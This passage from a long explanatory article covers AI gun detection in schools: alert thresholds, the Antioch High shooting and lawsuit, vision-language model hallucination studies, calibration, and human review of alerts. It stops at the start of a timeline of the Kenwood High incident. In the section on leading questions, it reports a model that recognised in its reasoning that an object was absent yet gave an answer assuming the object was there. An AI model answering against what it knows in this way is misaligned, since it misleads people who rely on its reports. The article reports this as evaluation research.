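Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 7,800 false alarms for each extra gun found. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds about 312,000 per extra gun, because most of the guns still missed are tiny or half hidden and score no higher than many harmless objects.

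Whether that is worth it depends on what an alert sets in motion. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged object is a gun, *M* the harm from missing a gun and *F* the harm from a false alarm. An alert is worth raising if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

A system that locks doors or calls the police automatically needs a much higher alert threshold than one that shows a picture to a trained reviewer. Suppose missing a gun is 100,000 times as bad as making a reviewer look at a harmless picture. The software should then send the reviewer any picture with more than a 0.001% chance of showing a gun. If a needless police response with drawn weapons is 1,000 times as bad as a needless look, then missing a gun is only 100 times as bad as a needless police response, and the police should come only if the chance is above 1%.

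Judging by its statement to WMAR-2 News, Omnilert has chosen a low threshold. The company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This choice is defensible as long as the reviewers catch the mistakes. Even the 34,700 false alarms in the table come to only 95 a day, or about 48 minutes of work at 30 seconds each. But someone has to be on duty around the clock, and Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, according to Matthews.

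The formula requires a real probability, and a detector's confidence score isn't one. At Kenwood, according to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm. Suppose that this score was accurate on the supplier's training pictures and that half of the objects in them were guns. A score of 0.9 then means that objects with this appearance are nine times as common among guns as among harmless objects. In a school where one hand-held object in a million is a gun, the chance that such an object is a gun is only about nine in a million. Both proportions are invented, but the same correction applies to any detector whose training pictures contain a much higher proportion of guns than its camera footage. An official who receives an alert marked "90%" may well think there is a 90% chance that the object is a gun.

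Stricter filters can also make a system miss more real events in practice. Dumitru and Spînu measured this for fire and smoke, not weapons. On 4,306 still images, filters for confidence, size and colour cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but the share of real fires and smoke detected fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. The researchers designed these filters to work with a check over several frames, which recovers many of the lost detections on video.

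### Waiting for three frames to agree

The simplest version of such a check raises an alert only if the system detects a gun in three frames in a row. Suppose the detector wrongly sees a gun in one harmless frame out of 1,000. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, and false alarms would practically disappear.

Brief errors, such as those from a passing shadow, are fairly close to independent, but errors over a phone that a student holds steadily are not, because the picture hardly changes. Suppose such an error has a 95% chance of repeating in the next frame. The chance of three errors in a row is then 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.0009. The rule therefore removes only about 10% of these false alarms, whereas it would remove all but one in a million if the errors were independent.

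A real system makes both kinds of error. If brief flickers caused 90% of the false alarms in the invented district and steadily held objects caused the other 10%, the rule would cut the total from 3,470 to about 313 a year, which is probably a good reason to use it. But nearly all of the remaining false alarms would come from steadily held objects. Requiring ten frames instead of three would reduce these only if the person moved or turned the object enough to change the picture.

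Dumitru and Spînu's results fit this pattern. Checking several frames before raising a fire or smoke alarm cut the number of harmless clips that triggered one from 13 of 25 to 1 of 25, and the system still detected 23 of the 24 real events. With so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. Their number-plate reader shows the method's limits more clearly. Combining readings from several frames increased the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. Most of the remaining plates were misread in almost every frame, for example with a 5 taken for an S, and Dumitru and Spînu write that no way of combining frames can fix these errors. A weapon detector faces the same kind of problem when a clarinet looks like a rifle from one camera angle.

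Requiring a detection in three consecutive frames also lowers recall. If the detector recognises a gun in 90% of frames, independently, it recognises it in any given three frames in a row only 73% of the time. The loss per incident is smaller, because a gun that stays in view gives the system many chances. Engineers can instead require any three frames out of five, which raises the figure to 99%, while the chance of a false alarm from independent errors rises only from one in a billion to about one in 100 million. In practice, misses are not independent, because a hand that covers most of the pistol in one frame will probably cover it in the next. Under either rule, a gun visible for only two frames can never trigger an alert.

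These rules make it hard to predict a detector's recall in a school from its recall in the laboratory. Dumitru and Spînu measured their weapon detector's recall on single images. Their complete system is stricter, which lowers recall, but having many chances to detect each weapon raises it.

### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, Solomon Henderson, 17, went into a restroom at Antioch High School in Nashville, posted photos and, according to news reports, began a livestream. According to Undark, he then walked into the cafeteria with a 9 mm semi-automatic pistol and fired 10 shots within 17 seconds. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then himself. Early reports listed one person wounded. A later lawsuit lists two, including Antonyous Henin, a student who says he had noticed Henderson in the cafeteria and wanted to help him.

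The school had no metal detectors, and Omnilert's software raised no alert for Henderson's gun. The district had bought the software in March 2023 under a two-year contract worth about $1 million and had installed it in all of its schools by February 2024.

WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* includes a statement from Omnilert about what the cameras covered. The software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room from where Henderson opened fire. Omnilert believes he kept the pistol hidden until the shooting. The company attributes the gap in coverage to the district, which decided where to install the software, and says a person watching the same camera would not have seen the gun either.

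District officials instead said that Henderson was too far from the cameras, Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. The lawsuit quotes Sean Braisted, the district's spokesman, as saying that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, maintained that the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gun was not visible.

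These explanations differ, although people have often reported them together as if they were the same. No detector could have found the pistol if it was outside the picture, but if it was in the picture and too far away, the software missed a visible gun, presumably because the gun covered too few pixels. Braisted may have been speaking loosely, since at other times he referred to the shooter's position relative to the cameras, which could mean either. The cafeteria camera's recording would settle the question, as long as the camera was working and someone checked whether the pistol ever appears in the footage.

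Both sides also point out that the software detected the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards, and Omnilert says the cafeteria camera was among those that detected them. This is decent evidence that the software was switched on and could recognise a drawn gun, but it doesn't show that Henderson's pistol was out of view, because the officers may have stood closer to the camera or held their weapons more openly.

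### Guns out of view and guns not recognised

Each kind of miss needs a different remedy. If the software fails to recognise a visible gun, a better model, a sharper camera or a lower threshold can help. If the gun is outside the picture, a school can only add cameras, turn them or run the software on more of them. If the gun is in a backpack, the school needs another kind of sensor, or a person who notices something.

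Suppliers' recall figures normally cover only the guns that appear in the picture. The chance that the whole system raises an alert is a product:

chance of an alert = chance that a covered camera sees the gun × recall for visible guns

If a school runs the software on a randomly chosen quarter of its cameras, and the software has a recall of 0.9, a gun that appears on one camera triggers an alert with a probability of 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. If an intruder carries a rifle past four cameras, the probability rises to 64%. If he keeps the gun in a bag until the last moment, the probability may never reach 22.5%. A sensible school would cover the entrances first instead of choosing cameras at random, but this only helps if the intruder arrives with the gun in hand, not if he draws it in the cafeteria.

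Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends running the software on every eligible camera where feasible, and the Nashville district has extended it to more cameras. Wider coverage is the obvious lesson from Antioch, but if the new cameras perform like the old ones, going from a quarter of the cameras to all of them quadruples the number of false alarms as well as the chance of detecting a gun.

The district also installed Evolv scanners at Antioch within days and later added them at other schools. If the alert rate in Nashville is the same as in Baltimore City, three in ten students will set off the scanners each morning.

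According to Musa, Fraser says the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response in less than 20 seconds. Henderson fired his ten shots in 17 seconds. Even if he had drawn the pistol in full view of a camera the software monitored just before firing, the alert could easily have arrived after the last shot, though it might have told the police where he was.

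### The survivor's lawsuit

Henin, who was also 17 at the time, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in Davidson County Circuit Court on 1 May 2026. He is suing Omnilert for product liability, negligent misrepresentation and violations of Tennessee's consumer protection law, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He accuses System Integrations of negligently installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. He wants compensatory damages, triple damages under the consumer law, attorney's fees and a jury trial. No court has established any of his allegations.

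Much of the complaint concerns advertising. Henin's lawyers say that Omnilert promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and claimed "unparalleled reliability". Futurism quotes them as saying the company also claimed that visual gun detection could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 shooting in Parkland. They allege that Omnilert knew or should have known that its product had serious limits, and that it did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible. They say that after the shooting at issue in the complaint, the company removed several phrases from its website, including "reliably" and "saves lives", and added a warning about false alerts.

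Omnilert denies that the system malfunctioned. If the footage supports its explanation, that is a good answer to the charge that the software failed to recognise a gun, but a weaker one to the charge about advertising. A buyer who read that the product detects firearms before a shot is fired may not have realised that this depends on the attacker showing the gun early, to the right camera. Omnilert can reply that its contract was with a school district, which knew which cameras it had covered.

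### Evidence of benefit

Suppliers and districts mostly cite counts of detected guns as proof that the technology works. Carder mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms, and Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports Braisted's statement that Nashville's system had detected guns before. ZeroEyes reports more than 1,000 detections, including some of fake guns.

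Such counts show that the software can find real guns outside a laboratory, but how much safety they represent depends on who was carrying the guns. Several of Omnilert's correct detections at Antioch were of guns carried by police officers after the shooting was over. A count of six firearms would be much more impressive if students were carrying them into a building than if they belonged to police.

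Officials in both Baltimore school systems describe their equipment mainly as a deterrent. Rogers told her board that she saw no way to count the people the cameras might have deterred, and the chief of staff of Baltimore City's schools said that the scanners find so few weapons that they seem to be a deterrent. The second argument is weak because scanners would also find few weapons if hardly any students had ever brought one, or if the scanners missed them. Deterrence is possible, but to show it, a district would have to compare the number of weapons found by other means before and after installation, or at schools with and without the equipment.

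Chad Marlow, who works on school surveillance at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Musa that the technology has "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting. He argues that it identifies weapons poorly, mistaking broomsticks for rifles and rulers for knives, and that attackers usually hide a gun until just before they use it, so even perfect software would leave nobody time to intervene. The second argument is stronger, and what happened at Antioch supports it. But "zero" goes too far. Braisted thinks an alert would have improved the response in cases where an armed intruder comes from outside or walks the halls with the weapon drawn. His example is the Covenant School, a private school about 10 miles from Antioch where an attacker killed six people in March 2023. His view is plausible, though his district had bought the software. Even if an alert came too late to prevent the first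 shot, police could use it to decide which corridor to go to.

No study has shown that visual gun detection prevented a school shooting. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who co-directs the Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention at the University of Michigan, say the technology is too new for such data. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

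Shootings are too rare for a small study to detect a benefit from gun detection. Suppose that one school in 2,000 has a shooting each year and that gun detection halves the number. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 91,000 school-years with the software and as many without it. The 600 or so schools that use Omnilert would take about 150 years to accumulate the school-years with the software. A supplier that claims to have proved prevention after a few years is therefore almost certainly overstating its evidence. The lack of proof is not evidence that the technology fails, because nobody could have produced that proof yet.

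Schools must decide without that proof whether to buy the technology, and the money has other uses. Zimmerman sees no reason not to use it if it is affordable, but thinks a school trying to stop a gun at the door has already lost the child who is carrying it. David Riedman, who maintains the K-12 School Shooting Database, doubts that faster alerts solve a real problem. In comments quoted by Futurism, he says he has never seen a school shooting in which notification was lacking, and that the money could have paid for a counsellor.

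Districts could get a rough estimate of recall much sooner by reviewing cases in which teachers or police found a gun at a school without the software's help. They could check the recordings to see whether the gun came into view of a camera the software monitors, which measures coverage, and if it did, whether the software flagged it, which measures recognition. Within a few years, a large district, or several districts pooling their cases, could collect enough of them to replace the supplier's figure with their own.

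## How vision-language models and AI agents identify weapons

A detector with the single label "weapon" can only mark a clarinet as a weapon or ignore it. A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so it can output "a clarinet", "a student with a musical instrument" or "a rifle", along with a reason. This makes it attractive for checking a detector's alerts. But its output depends on the wording of the question as well as on the picture, which makes new errors possible.

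### From image patches to a written answer

A vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a language model and a network that connects them (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). A school official might give such a model a frame from a corridor camera and ask, "Is there a weapon in this image?"

The software first shrinks the frame and cuts it into square patches. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, uses patches of 14×14 pixels, so an image of 336×336 pixels yields 576 patches (24 × 24). The encoder turns the 588 colour values in each patch (14 × 14 × 3) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a dark patch also reflects the hand beside it. The connecting network converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for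 words, and the model processes them and the question as one sequence.

The language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for coming next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all words

If "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and every other word scores too low to matter, "Yes" has a probability of 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and the model will usually write "Yes". The model then adds "Yes" to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next word. Each word depends on the picture, the question and the words already written, so a wrong first word can lead to a fluent description of a gun that isn't there.

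Developers usually take an existing image encoder and language model, train them together on captioned images, and then fine-tune them on questions about images. The language model learns from all this text which things tend to occur together. This helps it identify a half-hidden object, but can also lead it to report an object that isn't in the image.

An object detector draws a box around each weapon it reports, so a reviewer knows where to look. A vision-language model can say that an image contains a weapon without marking where it is, although some models can return coordinates on request. It also answers in words, without a confidence score. A developer with access to the word probabilities can see the probability of that answer, such as 73%, but a user of an ordinary chat window cannot.

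### Objects that are not in the picture

When a model reports an object that is not in the image, researchers call it object hallucination. In 2023, Li and colleagues built a test for it called POPE. They asked models six yes/no questions about each of 500 everyday photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions were about objects in the picture and half were about absent ones. The researchers chose the absent objects in three ways, and the choice made a large difference to the results, even for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models. The last column is calculated from their reported accuracy and recall.

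| How the researchers chose the absent objects | Accuracy | "Yes" to an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.7% | 16% |
| Most common in the whole collection | 81.4% | 31% |
| Most often found with the objects in the picture | 74.4% | 45% |

Three of the other models answered "yes" to nearly everything. One of them, LLaVA, did so 99% of the time on the hardest version and was 51% accurate, about the same as random guessing.

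The last row matters most for weapons. If a model tends to add a mouse to a picture of a laptop and keyboard, it may add a pistol to a picture of a holster or a man in camouflage. POPE did not test this, since its objects were mostly everyday things such as furniture and food, but the mechanism would be the same.

Longer answers more often mentioned objects that weren't in the image. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a short caption, 33% of its captions mentioned at least one absent object. When they asked for a brief description, which came out about 40% longer, 63% did. InstructBLIP wrote very short answers to both requests, and fewer than 4% of them mentioned an absent object. A security product that has a model write a full incident report therefore runs a higher risk of describing objects that aren't there.

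All of these models are more than three years old, and some of POPE's labels were wrong. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a corrected set, published in 2025, which also removes ambiguous cases. But newer models still make this error. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 258 photographs. The models correctly confirmed an object in the picture 97.4% of the time. When the question named an absent object that resembled one in the picture, such as a magazine in a picture of a newspaper, they answered correctly only 77.8% of the time. The error rate on ordinary objects should be lower, because the researchers picked the most confusing pair they could find in each photograph, but confusing objects are the ones that matter for gun detection.

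### Small and unfamiliar objects

Vision-language models can lose even more detail than detectors when they shrink a picture. In the earlier wide-angle corridor camera example, a handgun 5 metres away covers 38×27 pixels of the full frame. If the software shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 336 pixels wide, the gun measures about 7×5 pixels and fills a sixth of one patch. The encoder has to represent the gun, the hand and part of the sleeve in a single vector. At 15 metres, the gun measures only about 2×2 pixels in the shrunken frame.

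Many current models accept larger images or cut them into tiles, which reduces the problem. Someone who already knows where to look can also crop the picture. A 336×336-pixel crop from the original frame would keep the nearer gun at 38×27 pixels, an area equal to about five patches. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) gives 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the same questions about small objects and compares their accuracy with people's. A buyer can copy this design to find out how much these methods help.

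Models also miss things that rarely appear online. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini, without extra training, found 79% to 82% of the products most common on the web, such as AirPods, but only 30% to 32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 pictures online. Such equipment may be harder to recognise for other reasons too, but the result suggests that a model would do better on a common police pistol than on a home-made or 3D-printed gun. Nobody should assume that a model can recognise such a gun until they have tested it.

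### Questions that take the weapon for granted

Unlike "Is he holding a gun?", the question "Which hand is the gun in?" assumes that there is a gun. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that such questions can lead eyewitnesses to report objects they never saw. Wang and colleagues tested whether these questions also mislead models, using the same photographs for every type of question.

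| Object in the question | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Absent look-alike | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Absent, no resemblance, taken for granted | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | 72.8% |
| Absent look-alike, taken for granted | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 43.5% |

In the last two rows, a correct answer had to reject the premise, for example by pointing out that there is no magazine. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did this for 74.8% of the look-alikes, and the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, for 1.9%. A language model graded the answers, and people agreed with 95.5% of its grades in a sample of 200. Using a second model from another company as the grader changed the average from 43.5% to 42.4%, so the grading does not explain the result.

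Switching on reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, lowered the average score of the five models that had it from 60.9% to 40.2% on the hardest questions. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. When Wang and colleagues asked it whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign, it wrote in its reasoning that there was no license plate, added "But I have to answer the question", and chose right. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly.

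The test offered only two options in each leading question, included no guns, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so its percentages do not apply to a security product. But leading questions are easy to avoid. An operator can ask "What is this person holding?" instead of "What type of gun is this?", and a developer can have the software check whether the object is present before any other question about it.

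*Binary Verification for Zero Shot Vision* (2026) describes a more systematic version. The software lists candidates, such as "pistol", "phone" and "clarinet", and gives each to the model as a separate true-or-false claim. If the model marks exactly one as true, that is the answer. If it marks several as true, the model chooses among them, and if it marks none, the software goes back to the original multiple-choice question. The paper reports significant improvements on all three types of task tested, with no further training. For weapons, the software should return "cannot tell" when the model rejects every candidate, rather than repeat the question, because forcing the model to pick one risks a false alarm.

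### Choosing "normal" when no crime stands out

The 2023 models answered "yes" too often. Models can make the opposite error, choosing "Normal" too often, when that option appears alongside a list of crimes. Thuau, Haidar and Chelouah (2025) tested this in *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection*, using a collection of surveillance videos called UCF-Crime. They asked three models, without any extra training, to sort the videos into 13 types of incident (such as robbery, arson and shooting) and "Normal". They started with 20% of the videos, then ran the whole collection to check the pattern of errors.

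Ovis-8B, the best model, chose the right category for 65.31% of the videos, compared with 51.26% for QwenVL and 47.77% for LLaVA. Half of the collection's 1,900 videos are normal, so a program that always answered "Normal" would score 50%. Thuau and colleagues found that the models tended to choose "Normal" when uncertain, and as a result Ovis-8B correctly labelled a very high share of the normal videos. Its accuracy on the videos that show an incident would be about 31% if it labelled every normal video correctly, or 41% if it labelled 90% of them correctly.

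In most of its other errors, the model confused similar crimes, such as arson with explosion or assault with fighting. The researchers merged nine of the categories into three broad groups and dropped three others, and accuracy rose to 81%, though having fewer choices would have raised it anyway. They dropped shooting, the category a school would care about most, because the model confused it with so many others.

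The study measured how well models identify types of crime, not guns. A model can correctly label a video "Robbery" without detecting the robber's pistol, or "Shooting" because people are running. Despite the low score, the models can still be useful on surveillance video. When asked only whether a clip showed a fight, Ovis-8B answered correctly for 95.8% of 2,000 clips, half of which showed one.

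Nobody appears to have published a test of 2026 models on firearms in ordinary camera footage. The nearest safety test, *SAFIRE* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), put 193,000 multiple-choice questions about 9,700 images of fire and smoke to ten open models, which averaged 61.9% accuracy. Training the image encoders on 7% of the project's data raised their accuracy at classifying fire scenes from 20.1% to 64.5%. This gives good reason to expect general-purpose models to improve with training on relevant pictures, but results on fire are a poor guide to how well the models identify guns.

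### A second model that checks the detector's alerts

A vision-language model is too slow and expensive to run on every frame from thousands of cameras, so Thuau and colleagues recommend using it only on frames that a detector flags. In their test of fight detection, a small conventional network was about as accurate as a fine-tuned LLaVA (90.75% against 90.87%) and took less than half the energy to train. They did not test the two models in sequence. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* (2026) promotes the same idea for its Metropolis platform, where a vision-language model verifies events before human operators receive them. NVIDIA is describing a product it sells, so its account is not a substitute for a test.

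In a design that Mandal and colleagues published in June 2026, a YOLOv8 detector searches live video for guns, knives and blunt objects. When a score passes the threshold, the system collects selected frames from about five seconds before, during and after the detection. A waiting period prevents it from analysing the same object repeatedly. A vision-language model then screens a few of these frames and drops the case if it finds no suspicious behaviour. Otherwise, a second stage examines the behaviour in more detail and writes a security report. The software then grades the threat as low, medium, high or critical and sends alerts by email and desktop notification.

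Mandal and colleagues measured only the detector's performance, which an earlier section covers, and give no error rates for the vision-language stages. It is therefore unclear whether those stages remove false alarms, real alarms or neither. The design also has a flaw for schools, because the first stage judges behaviour instead of checking the object. It may miss a student who calmly carries a real pistol down a corridor and flag one who swings an umbrella at a friend.

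How much a second model helps depends on whether it fails on the same images as the first. The hypothetical district from the previous section had 3,470 false alarms and 1.8 correct alerts a year. Suppose it adds a vision-language model that confirms 90% of the real guns the detector flags.

| System | False alarms a year | Correct alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 3,470 | 1.8 | 0.05% |
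| Second model wrongly confirms 5% | 174 | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| Second model wrongly confirms 40% | 1,388 | 1.6 | 0.1% |

A supplier might find the 5% error rate by testing the second model on a wide range of harmless pictures. In use, though, the only harmless pictures it receives are those that have already fooled the detector, and its error rate on those could well be 40%. The two models may make the same mistakes because they work from the same pixels and may have learned from similar photographs of guns. If blur has erased the difference between a phone and a pistol, neither model can tell them apart.

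The vision-language model may also make different errors because it can use the whole scene, such as a music stand next to the clarinet, and has words for far more objects. The SCI2S group's second model, which reduced false positives, supports this idea, although it was not a vision-language model.

A district could answer the question from its own records by running the second model on a few hundred past false alarms and on every available alert for a real or staged gun, then counting how many of each it confirms. The second model should get a full-resolution crop, so that it has more detail than the detector had. The prompt should not mention the detector's verdict, because leading questions such as "The detector found a gun. Do you agree?" mislead these models.

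Whatever the result, this check has the same limit as human review and cannot find a gun that the detector missed.

### Confidence, calibration and the option not to answer

A model that can abstain, by answering "I cannot tell", makes fewer errors if it does so when it would otherwise be wrong. To do this, it needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. In this invented example, a calibrated model has sorted 1,000 images into "weapon" and "no weapon".

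| Confidence | Images | Correct answers | Share answered if the model stops here | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 89.4% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 100% | 83.5% |

If the model answers every time, it makes 165 errors. If it abstains on the 200 least certain images, it makes 85, and if it answers only half of the images, it makes 25. The images it skips still need a decision. If the software treats "cannot tell" as "no weapon", some of the abstentions become missed weapons. If it passes them to a human reviewer, someone has to look at 200 or 500 images.

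Abstention can work even with badly calibrated scores, as long as doubtful images get lower scores. If the model had given the three groups scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, it would have been overconfident, but a threshold of 0.96 would still have separated the worst group. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, for example to decide whether a 2% chance of a gun justifies calling the police.

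High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. In Thuau and colleagues' results, LLaVA answered 90.6% of the questions about fights correctly, but its log loss was 0.706. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Always giving both answers 50% would produce a slightly lower, and so better, log loss of 0.693. LLaVA probably did worse than this because it sometimes put almost all of the probability on the wrong answer. Fine-tuning cut the log loss to 0.535 and left the accuracy nearly unchanged.

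*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small separate network to predict when a model's label is wrong. The model is CLIP, a simpler kind of vision-language model that doesn't write text. CLIP turns the image and each candidate label into vectors and picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. The standard way to estimate its uncertainty is to subtract the probability of the winning label from 1. ViLU's network instead uses the image vector, the winning label's vector, and a blend of all candidate labels weighted toward those relevant to the image. This lets it learn, for example, that "ocean liner" is a doubtful answer when "container ship" is also on the list.

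The researchers set each method to catch 95% of the wrong labels and measured what share of the correct labels it also flagged. Averaged over 13 image collections, the standard method flagged 70.6% of the correct labels and ViLU flagged 29.9%. But ViLU had trained on examples from the same collections. When it trained instead on captioned pictures from the web, it flagged 68.6% of the correct labels on 12 collections that were new to it, compared with 70.5% for the standard method.

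The next table treats these averages as if they came from one collection of 1,000 images. CLIP's average accuracy of 62.7% means 627 correct and 373 wrong labels, and each method lets 19 of the wrong ones through.

| Method | Correct labels withheld | Labels still given | Accuracy of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 443 | 203 | 91% |
| ViLU, trained on the same collection | 187 | 459 | 96% |
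| ViLU, trained on web pictures | 430 | 216 | 91% |

ViLU more than doubles the number of usable answers on familiar images but barely helps on unfamiliar ones. Lafon and colleagues' own figures put it behind the standard method on four of the 12 new image collections, although they write that it does better on all 12. On one of the four, a collection of car models, ViLU flags 84.1% of the correct labels as wrong, compared with 73.4% for the standard method.

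Gun detectors have the same difficulty with new cameras, which suggests that an uncertainty estimate needs examples from the place where it will be used. It may not need many. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ViLU beat the standard method with 2.5% of the training data. Lafon and colleagues did not test ViLU on weapons. A large school district already has thousands of false alarms to train it on but very few pictures of real guns, so it would probably learn to recognise false alarms better than missed weapons.

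### What changes when an agent acts on the label

An AI agent passes a label such as "rifle" straight to its next step. The developer gives the model a list of actions, such as saving a clip, emailing the principal, locking a door or calling the police, and the model writes out which one to take and with what details. If it chooses to call the police, a description such as "Armed man at entrance B" becomes the text of the call. In Mandal and colleagues' design, the software sends its alerts automatically, so the first person to consider the label may be the recipient of an email marked "critical".

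An early error can also spread through an agent's later steps. Suppose the agent mistakes a tripod for a rifle and records "man with rifle near the gym". If it then generates the question "Where is the man with the rifle going?", it has given itself a leading question, because the wording assumes that the rifle is real. Wang and colleagues did not test agents, but their results give good reason to expect that the model will often describe the man's route without correcting the error. A developer can reduce this risk by making the agent recheck the original image before any serious action, using a neutral question and without its earlier notes.

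An agent can gather more evidence than a model that answers a single question, for example by zooming in, waiting for a clearer frame or requesting the view from another camera. But a second camera angle helps only if the model can match each object to the picture it appears in, and current models are not very good at combining pictures. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models report objects that are not there when they answer questions about several images. The 29 models tested averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 64.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 63.1%. Both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

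Under the invented costs in the previous section, an agent should call the police only if the chance of a gun is above 1%. If it estimates a 0.5% chance, it should only send the picture to a person. This works only if the developer sets a separate threshold for each action and the agent outputs a calibrated probability instead of a single "weapon: yes".

### Image moderation

Social media companies have for years let software block or remove pictures based on such labels. In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to internal Facebook documents, the company's systems could not consistently recognise videos of shootings filmed from the gunman's point of view, and at one point could not tell cockfights from car crashes.

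Recent systems use vision-language models for this work. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents one that takes the platform's rules as input along with the image. An operator can change the rules in plain language, for instance to allow hunting photographs, without retraining the model. The model returns a category, with or without an explanation, in a fixed format that other software can act on directly. With explanations, it takes about 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for GPT-4o.

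The researchers tested it on two public sets of weapon pictures, one of weapons in general and one of gunmen.

| Model | Weapons | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision-8B | 98.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 72.1% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-11B | 25.8% | 32.4% |
| LLaVAGuard-34B | 0.0% | 12.7% |

SafeVision's big lead on weapons nearly disappears on images of gunmen, which are closer to what a security camera records. LLaVAGuard scored zero, which Xu and colleagues attribute to training that did not carry over to new categories. Because LLaVAGuard is a specialised moderation model, its score shows that a safety product does not necessarily cover weapons.

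The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but they are probably recall, the share of weapon pictures that a model flags. A model that never flags a weapon would classify every harmless picture correctly, so a score of zero implies that the weapon set contains no harmless pictures. On such a set, a program that labelled every image a weapon would score 100%. The results therefore show how many weapon pictures each model would block, but not how many pictures of water guns, drills and umbrellas it would also block.

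SafeVision's main training and test collection has a similar problem. The researchers took pictures from the web and kept a harmful one only if four vision-language models all assigned it the same category. This removes many wrong labels, but also pictures that are hard for models to classify. SafeVision's 92.0% accuracy on that collection is therefore likely to be higher than its accuracy on the pictures users upload. It scored 91.3% on a smaller collection that the researchers labelled by hand, which is reassuring, although none of that collection's 15 categories is weapons.

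A wrongly blocked photograph does far less harm than a wrong call to the police, and the platform can restore it after a complaint. But wrongful blocks are much more common. A platform that checks 100 million harmless pictures a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them removes 100,000. Successful complaints also give the platform useful data by identifying false alarms, but it has no such record of missed weapon pictures unless other users report them.

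## Human review and the police response

Suppliers of visual gun detection have a person check alerts before the police respond, because an armed police stop cannot be undone, whereas a social media company can restore a photograph it blocked by mistake. The reviewer decides whether the object in the flagged image is a gun, then confirms or cancels the alert. This decision only helps if it reaches the people who act on the alert, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

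### Who checks the alerts

ZeroEyes has its own analysts review images from many customers. This gives them far more practice than a school employee would get, but they don't know when a particular school is holding a costume day. A customer's own staff know the building and can phone someone inside it, but most have other work to do, and an alert can arrive in the evening.

In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring team reviews the flags first and removes most of them. The rest go to the school district's Department of School Safety, whose staff either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it. A canceled alert should require no further action. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

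The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said emergency staff get the information once someone has verified a credible threat, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. But the students who later sued say the district had set up the software to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. If so, people with no part in verifying the threat received the picture at the same time as those responsible for verifying it.

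### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. The times from 7:04 p.m. onwards come from the district, except for the 7:21 dispatch. That time and some of the details come from the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Allen and his friends wait outside the school with Doritos from their coach |
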